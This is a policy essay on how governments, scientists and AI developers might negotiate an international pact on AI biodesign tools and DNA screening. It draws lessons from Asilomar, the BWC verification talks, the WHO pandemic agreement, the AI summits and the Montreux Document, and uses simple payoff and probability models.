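Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. The two presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

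Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. November's results were consistent with his assessment.

### What each government has said

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). But he also said that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. Fox News reported the same day that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These statements are compatible if Trump accepts national rules and rejects international ones, but he may not have a settled view.

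His administration's actions suggest that it prefers commitments it can control. The White House accord it signed with AI companies on 29 September 2026 is voluntary and creates no duties towards other countries. It has gone further on biology, with a call to enforce the BWC and new screening rules for anyone who buys DNA with federal money. American negotiators would probably find it easier to accept a text in which each country promises to run its own screening system than one that creates an international regulator.

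China is more open to international rules in principle. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a non-binding Chinese framework from that September lists help with biological weapons among AI's risks. Its binding AI rules have a different focus. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research institutes that offer no such service, so they would not cover a laboratory that builds a protein model for its own research.

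The European Union has a similar gap, although it is the most willing of these governments to write binding law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 26 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter biological model in the earlier example took. The Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. The Commission's proposed Biotech Act would cover DNA orders, so a pact on screening would add little to what EU members may soon require anyway, but a pact on releasing biodesign tools would need new European law.

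The United Kingdom is spending money on defences. In October 2026 it announced a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, whose main new body is an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million more, mostly as computing, model credits, access to models and technical help, according to the official description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The Lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. It will be an independent non-profit whose partners include Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds biological AI models.

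None of this restricts British developers or depends on what other countries do. The Lab could still help a pact by developing the tests that regulators lack, since it has biologists on staff and access to the best models, but this isn't among its first tasks.

India and the United Kingdom joined the United States and seven other countries in signing a declaration on technology security in San Francisco on 15 November. It covers sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. China, Russia and the EU did not sign. The declaration shows that the United States will sign joint texts with a group of trusted partners, and that India is willing to join them. India also belongs to the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical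 and biological weapons.

Russia's position remains the hardest to predict. In 2016 it proposed a convention against chemical and biological terrorism, so it has at least favoured a treaty aimed at non-state groups. But its accusations about laboratories in Ukraine have made Western governments suspicious of what it says about biology.

Putin joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The "peace declaration" that followed reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on nuclear risks but set no date. In *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) call it symbolic and note its lack of arms-control commitments. Still, the declaration came from the three presidents whose approval Lewis thought necessary. A sentence about AI and biological weapons in a future declaration now looks possible,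 though it would mostly repeat what all three countries promised when they joined the BWC.

### When one holdout can undo the rest

Lewis's view that an agreement without China has little value holds for some measures but not others. Protection from pandemics is what economists call a public good, because everyone benefits from it, including people who did not pay for it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the most careless resident.

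Open release of a dangerous biodesign tool is close to this case. Suppose ten countries have developers who could build the tool. Each country that holds it back loses research worth 1 unit. If nobody puts the tool online, every country avoids harm worth 3 units, so each gains 2 overall. If one country's developers release it, the other nine have each lost 1 unit and still face the harm.

Disease surveillance works differently because each country's effort adds some protection. Suppose taking part also costs 1 unit, and each participant gives all ten countries 0.3 units of protection by spotting outbreaks early. If all ten take part, each again gains 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2. If only six do, each participant still gains 6 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.8.

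| Countries taking part | Gain for each participant: holding back a tool | Gain for each participant: surveillance | Gain for each non-participant: surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | None left out |
| 9 | −1 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

As the last column shows, a country that stops contributing to surveillance saves 1 unit and loses only 0.3, so each country has a reason to let the others pay. In practice the incentive is weaker, because a country that watches for outbreaks protects its own people first. More equipment also doesn't always mean more protection. BioWatch, an American system meant to detect biological attacks on cities, raised false alarms when it picked up natural microbes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that the false alarms undermined trust in the system.

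Holding back a tool has the opposite problem. If the other nine countries comply, the tenth does best by complying too, because it gains 2 instead of nothing. But it has to believe that they will. Suppose a government thinks each of the other nine has an independent 90% chance of complying. Its expected gain is:

3 × 0.9⁹ − 1 ≈ 0.16

If a government lowers its estimate to 85%, the result is about −0.3 and it should stay out. A small loss of confidence is enough to make a sensible government refuse, even if it wants the pact to succeed. Regular contact between testers could raise that confidence, which is a good argument for the US-China dialogue even though its results have been dull.

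In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith argues that Washington and Beijing share an interest in cooperating because openly available biological models belong to no state and endanger all of them. He wants the two governments to seek common screening standards and would even allow some exchange of intelligence. The shared interest is real, but it may not be enough to bring them to an agreement.

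A holdout may also gain from openness in other ways, such as prestige or customers for its biotechnology companies. If it values those benefits at more than 2 units, it will release the tool whatever the others do. Each of the other nine would then go from a gain of 2 units to a loss of 1, a combined drop of 27 units. To avoid that, they could offer the holdout a lot to join, such as free use of tools or help with vaccines.

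The example is harsher than reality because a country outside the pact may need time to build an equivalent tool. If that takes two years, everyone else has two more years to improve vaccines and screening. Many countries could not build the best tools, so a pact on release could begin with the few that can. China is clearly one of them, so Lewis is right about this part of a pact.

DNA screening would help even if only some countries joined the pact, provided attackers don't know which suppliers skip it. If 80% of suppliers screen and an attacker picks one at random, the first order has a 20% chance of reaching a supplier that doesn't. Raising the share to 90% halves that chance. If the attacker already knows which suppliers to try, the laxest country matters most. Governments could therefore start with whichever countries are ready, but would eventually need the rest.

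### The right to peaceful biology

Countries that import most of their biotechnology also object because they fear that security rules will become a pretext for excluding them. The BWC gives them a legal argument. Article X promises peaceful exchange, including of scientific and technological information, which plausibly covers a model's weights. The article also requires members to avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of other members.

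*BWC Article X* (Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, 2025) traces the promise to a Soviet-bloc draft of 1971, worded much like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Non-aligned countries then added a duty to cooperate in developing biology. Few governments objected, and the promise gave countries that had never wanted biological weapons a reason to join.

The dispute grew in the 1990s, during talks on a verification protocol, when some members complained that export controls, especially those of the Australia Group, discriminated against poorer countries. China was among those that wanted to remove all restrictions on trade between members. Others wanted a body that could rule on refused exports. The talks collapsed before members settled the dispute.

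Cuba, Iran and Venezuela still argue that American sanctions and embargoes violate Article X by keeping medical and biological supplies from them. The governments they accuse reply that they provide a lot of assistance and do not block legitimate transfers. Neither side can prove its case, because the treaty has no agreed standard for how much exchange is enough. Since 2011, members have been encouraged to report every two years on how they carry out Article X, but Shearer and colleagues count only 39 reports from 12 countries and the EU, plus those from an international partnership against weapons of mass destruction.

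Managed access would bring the same dispute to biodesign tools. Suppose a scientist in Tehran asks to use a vaccine design tool on an American server and gets no reply. The developer may have doubts about the project, or its lawyers may worry about sanctions. Iran would call the lack of a reply a breach of Article X in either case.

Supporters of a pact can answer that the treaty protects peaceful exchange but also forbids members to help anyone make biological weapons, so some control over the most dangerous tools carries out the treaty. This reply is sound only if the controls are narrow and the decisions fair. A developer that refuses an applicant should have to give a reason, and the applicant should be able to appeal to reviewers from more than one country. Without these safeguards, a government cannot tell whether a refusal was made for security reasons or for commercial or political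 ones.

A pact could also define the assistance more precisely than Article X does. BWC members have discussed a cooperation scheme with a voluntary trust fund and a steering group of 20 countries. Shearer and colleagues find most agreement on a body that helps countries cooperate, and much less on one that judges whether they have done enough. A pact could take the same approach by listing what each richer member will provide, such as a number of training places or hours of computing. Poorer countries could then check whether they were getting what they were promised, which they cannot do now.

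### The fear of falling behind

Richer countries worry about losing their lead. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. McGuire observed that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Each government can suspect that the other wants rules mainly to slow it down. China has some reason to suspect this, because Washington has just tightened chip controls in the same week as a friendly summit.

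For biodesign tools, this objection is weaker than it sounds. The race that worries both governments is about the largest AI models and the chips that train them, and most biodesign tools need very little of either. A rule that delayed a few risky tools would barely affect that race, though it could affect biotechnology companies, which both governments consider strategic.

Scientists worry more about the delay that safety tests would cause, and about losing the chance to check and improve each other's models. An international rule would partly ease the worry about delay, because rivals abroad would have to wait too. In this respect, scientists should prefer a pact to a strict national law, which would delay only those in that country. Rivals working outside the pact would still get ahead unless journals and funders everywhere asked for the same tests.

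A common rule would not prevent the loss of openness. Outside researchers find errors in models and adapt them for uses the developers never considered, and restrictions would stop some of that work. The best way to limit this loss is to restrict very few tools, perhaps fewer than are on RAND's Red list, since testing may show that some of those need no restriction.

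## What do earlier meetings and negotiations show?

Scientists and governments have tried several times to write common rules for risky biology and for AI. Scientists usually finished a text within months, but laboratories changed what they did only when somebody with money or legal power adopted the text. Negotiations between states took years, and one government could stop them. Switzerland and the private security industry used a third approach, in which a few states first issued a statement and companies later helped to write a code.

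### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a bacterium with the wrong gene might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they had discussed the dangers.

They held the discussion over three and a half days in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 people came, mostly molecular biologists, and the organisers also invited lawyers and journalists. The biologists grouped experiments by estimated risk and matched each group with precautions. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory habits, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The biologists advised against a few experiments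 altogether. The organisers wrote up the conclusions during the last night, and nearly everyone voted for them in the morning.

The vote was not binding, but NIH, the American funder of medical research, had already appointed an advisory committee on the subject, which first met the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that laboratories had to follow to get its funding. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the Asilomar statement was the blueprint for these guidelines and also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories still use. Other countries wrote similar rules. When the feared accidents did not happen, NIH relaxed many of its restrictions.

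People who want scientists to govern themselves cite Asilomar more than any other precedent, but its circumstances were unusually favorable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those relied on public grants, and physical containment works the same way in any country. Developers of biodesign tools are more scattered, and their precautions don't carry over when someone copies a model.

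The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. According to Rice University, people considered the subject largely resolved because of the BWC, although the Soviet Union was expanding its secret programme at the time. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree on how to prevent accidents, which none of them wanted, but much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse.

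### Protein designers copy the model

In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a safety summit for people who design proteins with AI. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that Asilomar was the "explicit model" for the summit. A panel that included Haydon then prepared the statement *Responsible AI x Biodesign*, and the organisers presented it at a conference in Boston in March 2024.

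The signatories promised to test models before release and to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. They also agreed to report on their research practices and to help respond to emergencies such as pandemics. Over 90 researchers signed at first, and the number later passed 170. Frances Arnold, another Nobel laureate in chemistry, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, were among the early signatories. People who don't develop such tools could sign a separate list of supporters.

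The organisers did not intend to enforce the commitments, and a signature did not commit the signatory's employer. GeekWire also noted that no researchers from Google DeepMind were among the early signatories, although the company makes AlphaFold, the best-known AI tool for protein structures. A spokesperson pointed to Google's own AI principles and said the company had consulted outside experts before releasing AlphaFold. That approach may have been just as careful, but it meant one of the field's leading developers initially followed its own rules, which it could change alone.

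There is little evidence on whether the signatories have kept their promises. No public audit seems to exist, and the statement did not provide for an inspector to carry one out. Epoch AI's low count of models with safeguards does not settle the question, because most developers never signed, and a signatory could test a model and find that it needs no safeguard. A better check, which a graduate student could do in a few weeks, would be to count how many of the models signatories have released since March 2024 came with a published safety test.

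The new US screening policy has since made the promise about DNA suppliers compulsory for federally funded life scientists, but it came from President Biden's executive order, so the protein designers deserve little credit for it. Haydon called implementation "the next and most important step" and expected to work on it with funders and publishers. Nobody filled the role NIH had in 1976, when it funded the research and already had a committee in place.

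### Guidelines from Tianjin

The *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* began with a Chinese proposal to members of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2015. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, later developed the proposal with scientists from about 20 countries. They finished in 2021, roughly six years after it was made.

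The result is a list of ten short principles on subjects such as training, managing research and publishing results. They are voluntary and kept general so that a university or academy can use them to write its own code. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed them, and China has since tried to get BWC members to endorse them too.

According to CBW Events, at the BWC working group's session in August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentions the guidelines, and Russia opposed the deletion. Iran wanted members to "take note" of the guidelines rather than "acknowledge" them, as the draft said. China replied that an earlier version had said "endorse" and that it would not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

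The guidelines contain hardly anything that a government would need to fear, and an American university helped to write them, so the quarrel is more likely about whether to give China credit than about the content. This suggests that a text written jointly by American and Chinese experts may not pass easily once it reaches diplomats. However, universities can use the guidelines whatever wording the diplomats choose, which is an advantage of a text that does not depend on government approval.

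### Twenty-seven entreaties

For Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, historians and scientists from Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute organised a three-day summit in California in February 2025. The participants spent the next three months drafting, revising and endorsing separate texts, which they called "entreaties", rather than voting on a joint statement at the end of the summit. Twenty-seven entreaties passed; according to Rice University, each needed the support of at least 10% of the attendees.

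One of these entreaties deals with AI and biotechnology. It calls for developers to build safeguards into new applications, and for screening that can recognise harmful molecules, including new ones designed by AI tools. It also proposes keeping confidential logs of DNA orders and sorting AI models into access levels by risk, much as laboratories have biosafety levels. It describes these access levels as insufficient on their own and suggests further measures, such as checking users' credentials. The participants had a recent example of how difficult it is to safeguard a model, because a user had undone Evo 2's data exclusions within a month of its publication. Another entreaty condemns biological weapons, which the organisers of the 1975 meeting had left off the agenda.

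The summit's texts are not binding. Rice University's library keeps them, and Luis Campos, a historian there who helped to organise the summit, has presented the results to scientists in Shenzhen. No funder had promised beforehand to act on the results.

The 10% rule let people with unusual ideas put them on record, which is useful at an early stage. But an entreaty could pass even if 90% of attendees did not support it, so the collection does not show what the participants as a group would accept, which a drafting summit needs to find out. The summit could still use the method for a first round, then ask which proposals most participants could accept.

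### Six years on a verification protocol

BWC members began negotiating a verification protocol in January 1995, after government experts had spent two years studying 21 possible ways to check compliance. Every member could take part. Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, led the talks for most of their duration.

The draft protocol would have been legally binding on every state that ratified it. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new international organisation would have visited some of them routinely and investigated suspected violations. By 2001 the negotiators had held more than 20 sessions and still disagreed about many passages, so Tóth wrote a compromise text of about 200 pages.

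On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text. Its negotiator argued that the checks would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The talks required consensus, so the rejection ended them. That December the United States also tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the BWC's review conference adjourned for a year without agreeing on a final declaration. Members later met every year to exchange views, but did not formally take up verification again until 2022.

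The United States was not solely to blame, because members were also still divided over export controls. Some of its critics may have been glad that they never had to vote. The American objection had some merit, since short visits would probably have missed a well-hidden programme, but supporters thought the protocol would at least make cheating riskier and more expensive.

The United States also changed presidents during the six years of talks. George W. Bush took office in January 2001, and within months his administration reviewed the draft and rejected it. The negotiators had spent most of their time on details that mattered only if every government still wanted the agreement at the end.

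### The BWC tries again

In December 2022 BWC members set up a working group on seven topics, including verification, science and cooperation. The group is open to all members and works by consensus, as the talks of the 1990s did. According to CBW Events, members gave it 60 working days over four years and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025. It can recommend measures, but only a review conference can adopt them.

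The members made the most progress on two new bodies, one to advise them on science and technology and one to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. In December 2024 the group's chair proposed a special conference to establish both without waiting for the next review conference. *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (CBW Events, 2024) reports that the consultations broke off on the penultimate day. One state had objected to the special conference, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, which does not name the state. In the closing speech, which CBW Events (2024) transcribed, the chair said that nobody had anticipated the interpretation voiced the evening before.

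The BWC Working Group met for another two weeks in August 2025 with the same seven topics on its agenda, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). It missed its target date in December. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the seventh session ended without a final report and that the chair called an extra session for February 2026.

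The share of the draft that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, then rose from about 60% to 75% during one week in February and reached 93.5% by the end of August. These figures overstate how close the delegates are to finishing. Delegates can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails, and on the first morning in August some refused to confirm passages they had accepted in informal talks. The hardest subjects also remain, above all the old dispute over refused exports.

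CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. In August the United States also caused some of the delay. It objected to letting non-members of the treaty pay into a cooperation fund, and it alone held up a sentence on how to choose experts from different regions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned on his last working day in Geneva that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement at the group's last session in December.

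The sessions also offer practical lessons about drafting. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) credits much of August's progress to smaller groups, in which the delegates with the strongest views looked for a compromise. But five groups met at the same time, and some countries had only one person in Geneva, who could not attend them all. Delegates also change over time. Before 2022, experts had taught many diplomats how scientific advice works, but by February 2026 CBW Events found perhaps a handful of them still taking part.

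Negotiators can lose time over a single word. In August delegates noticed that members had agreed in 2011 to report "biannually", which in English can mean either twice a year or every two years. They had to check the wording in the other five official languages, which in every case meant every two years. A pact on biodesign tools would contain many terms that are newer and less settled.

### A pandemic treaty without its annex

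The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate an agreement on pandemics, while COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a day. They adopted it in May 2025, about three and a half years later. The United States had stopped taking part after President Trump ordered it to leave the WHO. The agreement covers areas such as preventing outbreaks and making vaccines in more countries, and will be legally binding on states that ratify it.

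Negotiators of the WHO pandemic agreement put off the hardest question, which is what countries get in return for sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. The answer is supposed to go into an annex. *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (Africa Global Village, 2026) confirms that states cannot yet sign and ratify the agreement because they need the annex first. The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and asked for up to another year.

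The dispute is mostly about guaranteeing that countries that share a new virus will get vaccines made with it. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reported that nearly every regional bloc that spoke when talks resumed in September brought up contracts, and that developing countries wanted binding ones with drug makers. Those companies would have to honor the guarantee, but they are not parties to the treaty.

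The ninth round ended on 13 November. The negotiators announced significant progress on access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), and planned three more rounds for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

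Putting off the hard part helped governments adopt a treaty they might otherwise have lost, before the memory of COVID-19 faded further. But they also made the rest of the treaty wait for that part. With the ozone treaties, by contrast, states could ratify the Vienna Convention before anyone had written the Montreal Protocol. If the drafters of a pact on biodesign tools leave the technical thresholds to an annex, they could let states join the main text without it. Poorer countries may refuse, because the annex may also contain what they were promised in return, and they would lose their best means of pressure by signing early.

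Negotiators can also reach agreement by keeping the wording vague. Members of the UN's biodiversity convention had a similar dispute about who profits from genetic sequence data. In 2024 they agreed that companies using such data should pay into a fund, but the rates are only indicative and governments are invited, not required, to encourage payment. It is doubtful how much money the agreement will raise.

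The WHO annex also affects what a pact could contain, because it is meant to make countries share pathogen sequences quickly, while some proposals for biodesign tools would restrict data about pathogens. Even if those restrictions were narrow, the drafters would have to explain them to health ministries that have spent five years arguing for more sharing.

### The AI summits

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, with companies and researchers attending. Officials negotiated each summit's declaration over some months beforehand, and none is legally binding.

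The United States and China both signed the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but the summit's most useful product was arguably the evidence review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement that named help with making chemical or biological weapons as a possible severe risk of advanced AI. China took part but did not sign. In a separate text, sixteen AI developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to define by the next summit which risks they would consider intolerable, and to publish how they would keep their models below that level. Some published late or with little detail, but the public deadline did get several companies to write down policies they had not had before.

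About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech that too much regulation could kill the industry.

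At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, endorsed a declaration mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. The United States was again among the endorsers, but the declaration required very little of them and had moved far from the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

A summit can therefore get rival governments to sign the same statement within months. But the host largely chooses the subject, and each new host has chosen a different one. If one summit focused on biosecurity, the next host would not have to follow up on it.

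### Rules for private armed guards

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made private security companies rich, and it was often unclear which country's law applied to their guards. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross started talks on the problem in 2006. The talks gained urgency in September 2007, when guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Baghdad.

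Seventeen states, including the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, finished the *Montreux Document* on private military and security companies in September 2008, after consulting the industry and civil society. The document creates no new legal duties. Its first part sets out what existing international law requires of states that hire these companies, states where they work and states where they are based. The second part lists about 70 good practices, such as checking a company's record before giving it a licence. Nearly 60 states now support the document.

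A text for states could not set rules for when a guard may shoot, so companies, governments and civil society organizations negotiated a separate code of conduct covering the use of force, training and complaints. Fifty-eight companies signed it in Geneva in November 2010, and more than 700 had signed by September 2013. That month the three groups founded an association to certify and monitor companies and handle complaints. Each group has a third of the seats on its board.

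Only about 135 companies joined at the start, roughly one for every five that had signed the code. Some of the others may have gone out of business or never worked in a war zone, but the drop suggests that many companies were more willing to sign a promise than to let anyone check whether they kept it. The protein designers who signed their field's statement have not been asked to accept such checks.

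The code now has some legal force. The US State Department made membership of the association a condition for some of its large security contracts, and Swiss law requires companies that offer security services abroad from Switzerland to join. The scheme has done nothing to restrain companies whose customers don't care about it. Russia does not support the Montreux Document, and the Russian Wagner Group fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries without any such supervision.

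The sequence would suit biodesign tools fairly well. A small group of states, including China and the United States, could first spell out what the BWC already requires of states whose developers build the tools, states whose companies host them, and states that fund them. Developers, biosecurity experts and governments could then write the code of conduct for the people who release models. The weak point of the comparison is that a security company has a paying client who can insist on membership, while a university group that gives its model away does not. The group's funder, the journal that publishes its work and the website that hosts its weights would have to require membership instead.

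### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who drafted the text | Time taken | Did it bind anyone? | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | About 140 people, mostly biologists | Seven months from Berg's letter | No | NIH made similar rules a condition of grants in 1976 |
| Protein-design commitments, 2024 | Developers of AI tools for proteins | About five months | No | Over 170 signatures and no public audit |
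| Tianjin guidelines, 2021 | Universities and science academies | About six years from the first proposal | No | BWC members are still arguing over how to mention them |
| Asilomar anniversary, 2025 | Groups of attendees | Three months after the meeting | No | A library holds 27 separate texts |
| BWC protocol, 1995–2001 | BWC members | More than six years, unfinished | It would have bound states that ratified it | The United States rejected it and the talks ended |
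| BWC working group, since 2022 | BWC members | Nearly four years so far | No, it makes recommendations | The last session is due in December 2026 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | WHO members | Three and a half years, and 18 months so far for the annex | It will bind states that ratify it | States cannot sign until the annex is ready |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Governments, with a separate text for companies in Seoul | Some months each | No | Each new host changed the subject |
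| Montreux Document and code of conduct | 17 states, then companies, governments and civil society | Under three years, then two more | Only through contracts and Swiss law | An association certifies and monitors companies |

These nine cases support only cautious lessons, because they are few, differ in almost every respect and are not a fair sample. People remember Asilomar and the failure of 2001 because one went so well and the other so badly, while other meetings of scientists produced statements that nobody now cites.

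With that caution, the order of events at NIH seems worth copying. The agency appointed its committee before the scientists met, so the committee was ready to consider their conclusions the next day. Organisers of a drafting summit could ask a few large funders, journals and model-hosting sites beforehand to promise to consider the result. One funder would not be enough, because many different agencies fund developers across two dozen countries. A funder that has promised to consider a text will also want a say in it, which might make the text weaker but more likely to survive.

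The consensus rule is the most obvious reason why the negotiations between states have gone so slowly. Suppose each state has a 99% chance of accepting a given text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is:

0.99 to the power of the number of states

This gives about 84% for the 17 states at Montreux and about 15% for the BWC's membership of nearly 190. The second figure is too low, because real governments do not decide independently and most small delegations will not block a text that everyone else wants. But 99% is too high for the few governments that object most often. The calculation supports James Lewis's advice to keep the number of participants small, at least until there is a text to join. The drawback is that the other 170 or so states would have had no say in that text.

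A pact that starts with a small group might be able to add members without weakening its terms. The Montreux Document grew from 17 states to nearly 60 with its text unchanged. Joining was easy because the document mostly restated existing law, so a pact that restricted the release of models would probably grow more slowly. The AI summits also suggest that weaker texts attract more support, since they gathered more signatures while the commitments in their declarations became weaker.

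It also seems to matter whether the people who must carry out a promise helped to write it. American drug companies had opposed routine visits to their plants before the United States rejected the BWC protocol, and the WHO's negotiators are now arguing about contracts with companies that are not parties to the treaty. The security companies helped to draft their own code and found it harder to call it unworkable. But taking part in the drafting also gives an industry the chance to weaken the text. The association responded by limiting companies to a third of the seats on its board, and the organisers of a summit on biodesign tools could apply the same limit to developers in the drafting group.

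## Who should draft the text, and where?

Even a cap of one third would give developers seats, and James Lewis has doubts about giving them any. In his CEPA article, he warns against letting business leaders sit as equals with states in a "Davos-style format", named after the Swiss resort where company heads and politicians meet every January. He fears that outsiders would turn the negotiations into "seminars". He also thinks that each extra party, even a government, makes agreement less likely, a claim simple enough to put into numbers.

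### What each extra consent costs

Suppose every party must consent, and each has a 90% chance of accepting the text, not the 99% assumed for Montreux and the BWC. The chance that all of them agree is then 73% (0.9³) for three parties, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty. If only the chance of agreement mattered, the United States, China and one other country should draft the pact alone.

But as before, the calculation wrongly assumes that governments decide independently. Iranian and Russian ministers met a week before the August session of the BWC's working group and agreed to cooperate more fully in several forums, including the BWC, according to CBW Events. Two objectors who coordinate should count as closer to one party than to two. Many small states also follow a neighbour or a regional group. If twenty parties follow three leaders, the chance of agreement goes back to 0.73.

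The calculation also treats the text as fixed, although negotiators change it as they talk. In August, BWC delegates reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on a science advisory body and on a cooperation body would mirror each other, because governments see the two as linked. An extra party can also make the others more willing to accept. Suppose the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom each have a 60% chance of accepting limits that leave China out, and a 90% chance if China is in. Without China, the probability that all three accept is 0.6³, or 0.22. If China also has a 90% chance of accepting, the probability that all four accept is 0.9⁴, or 0.66, which is three times as high. Lewis partly concedes this, since he sees little value in an agreement without China.

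A pact can also start before everyone has joined, as many treaties enter into force once a set number of states have ratified them. If any fifteen of the twenty parties are enough, the chance that the pact takes effect rises from 0.12 to about 0.99. If the fifteen must include both the United States and China, the chance is about 0.80, and nearly all the remaining risk is that one of those two won't ratify. A low threshold suits DNA screening better than limits on releasing models, because a single country outside the pact can undo those limits.

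The calculation counts only parties who must consent to the text. A protein designer who explains to diplomats what a test involves does not add another factor of 0.9. The arithmetic is therefore a reason to be careful about who gets a veto, but the objection about seminars needs separate support.

### The case for having developers in the room

The main reply to Lewis comes from Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), who organised the April conference at Asilomar. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, they argue that AI companies should help shape the rules from the start because they usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. Their example is Anthropic's decision on 7 April to restrict its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. They want a standing forum in which developers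 and outside security experts decide which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The outside experts are essential because a company may notice a new capability without knowing whether it would help anyone build a weapon.

The example concerns hacking, and it comes from a company with a large safety staff. A university group that releases a protein model may have nobody looking for dangerous capabilities, so it won't necessarily know about a risk before a government does. Herzog and colleagues also observe that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable models. There is good reason to listen to companies, but not to let them decide what the text says.

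A simpler argument for involving developers is that they would do most of the work, such as testing models, checking users, running hosted tools and reporting stolen weights. If diplomats require testing before release without asking developers how long a test takes, they may create a duty that nobody can carry out.

The same argument applies to institutional safety officers and poorly funded laboratories, which neither side of this dispute mentions. At India's AI summit in February 2026, a biosecurity specialist said that a single authority "sitting somewhere in Delhi" could not oversee everything, and that he wanted to prepare the biosafety and information-security officers at individual institutions to deal with AI. Another panellist called it a huge mistake to equate open source with danger, because laboratories with little money depend on open tools. Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific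 AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) has the transcript. A drafting group of ministries and leading developers would leave out the officers who do the checking and the users who would lose most from a clumsy rule.

### Who the developers are, and who could speak for them

"Developers" covers four different groups. University teams build most biodesign tools, and their code is often written by doctoral students or postdocs who may well change jobs before a pact is signed. Start-ups such as EvolutionaryScale, which made ESM3, have investors to satisfy and can be sold or shut down. The third group is large AI companies. Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold, while OpenAI and Anthropic make general models that can operate other people's tools. The fourth group hosts models and data online. Hugging Face and GitHub hold weights and code, and public databases such as GenBank in the United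 States hold the sequences that many models learn from.

Nearly every team uses one of a few hosts to share its models. If those hosts refused to carry covered models without a test report, they would affect more teams than signatures from individual laboratories would. A determined team could still put its weights on its own website.

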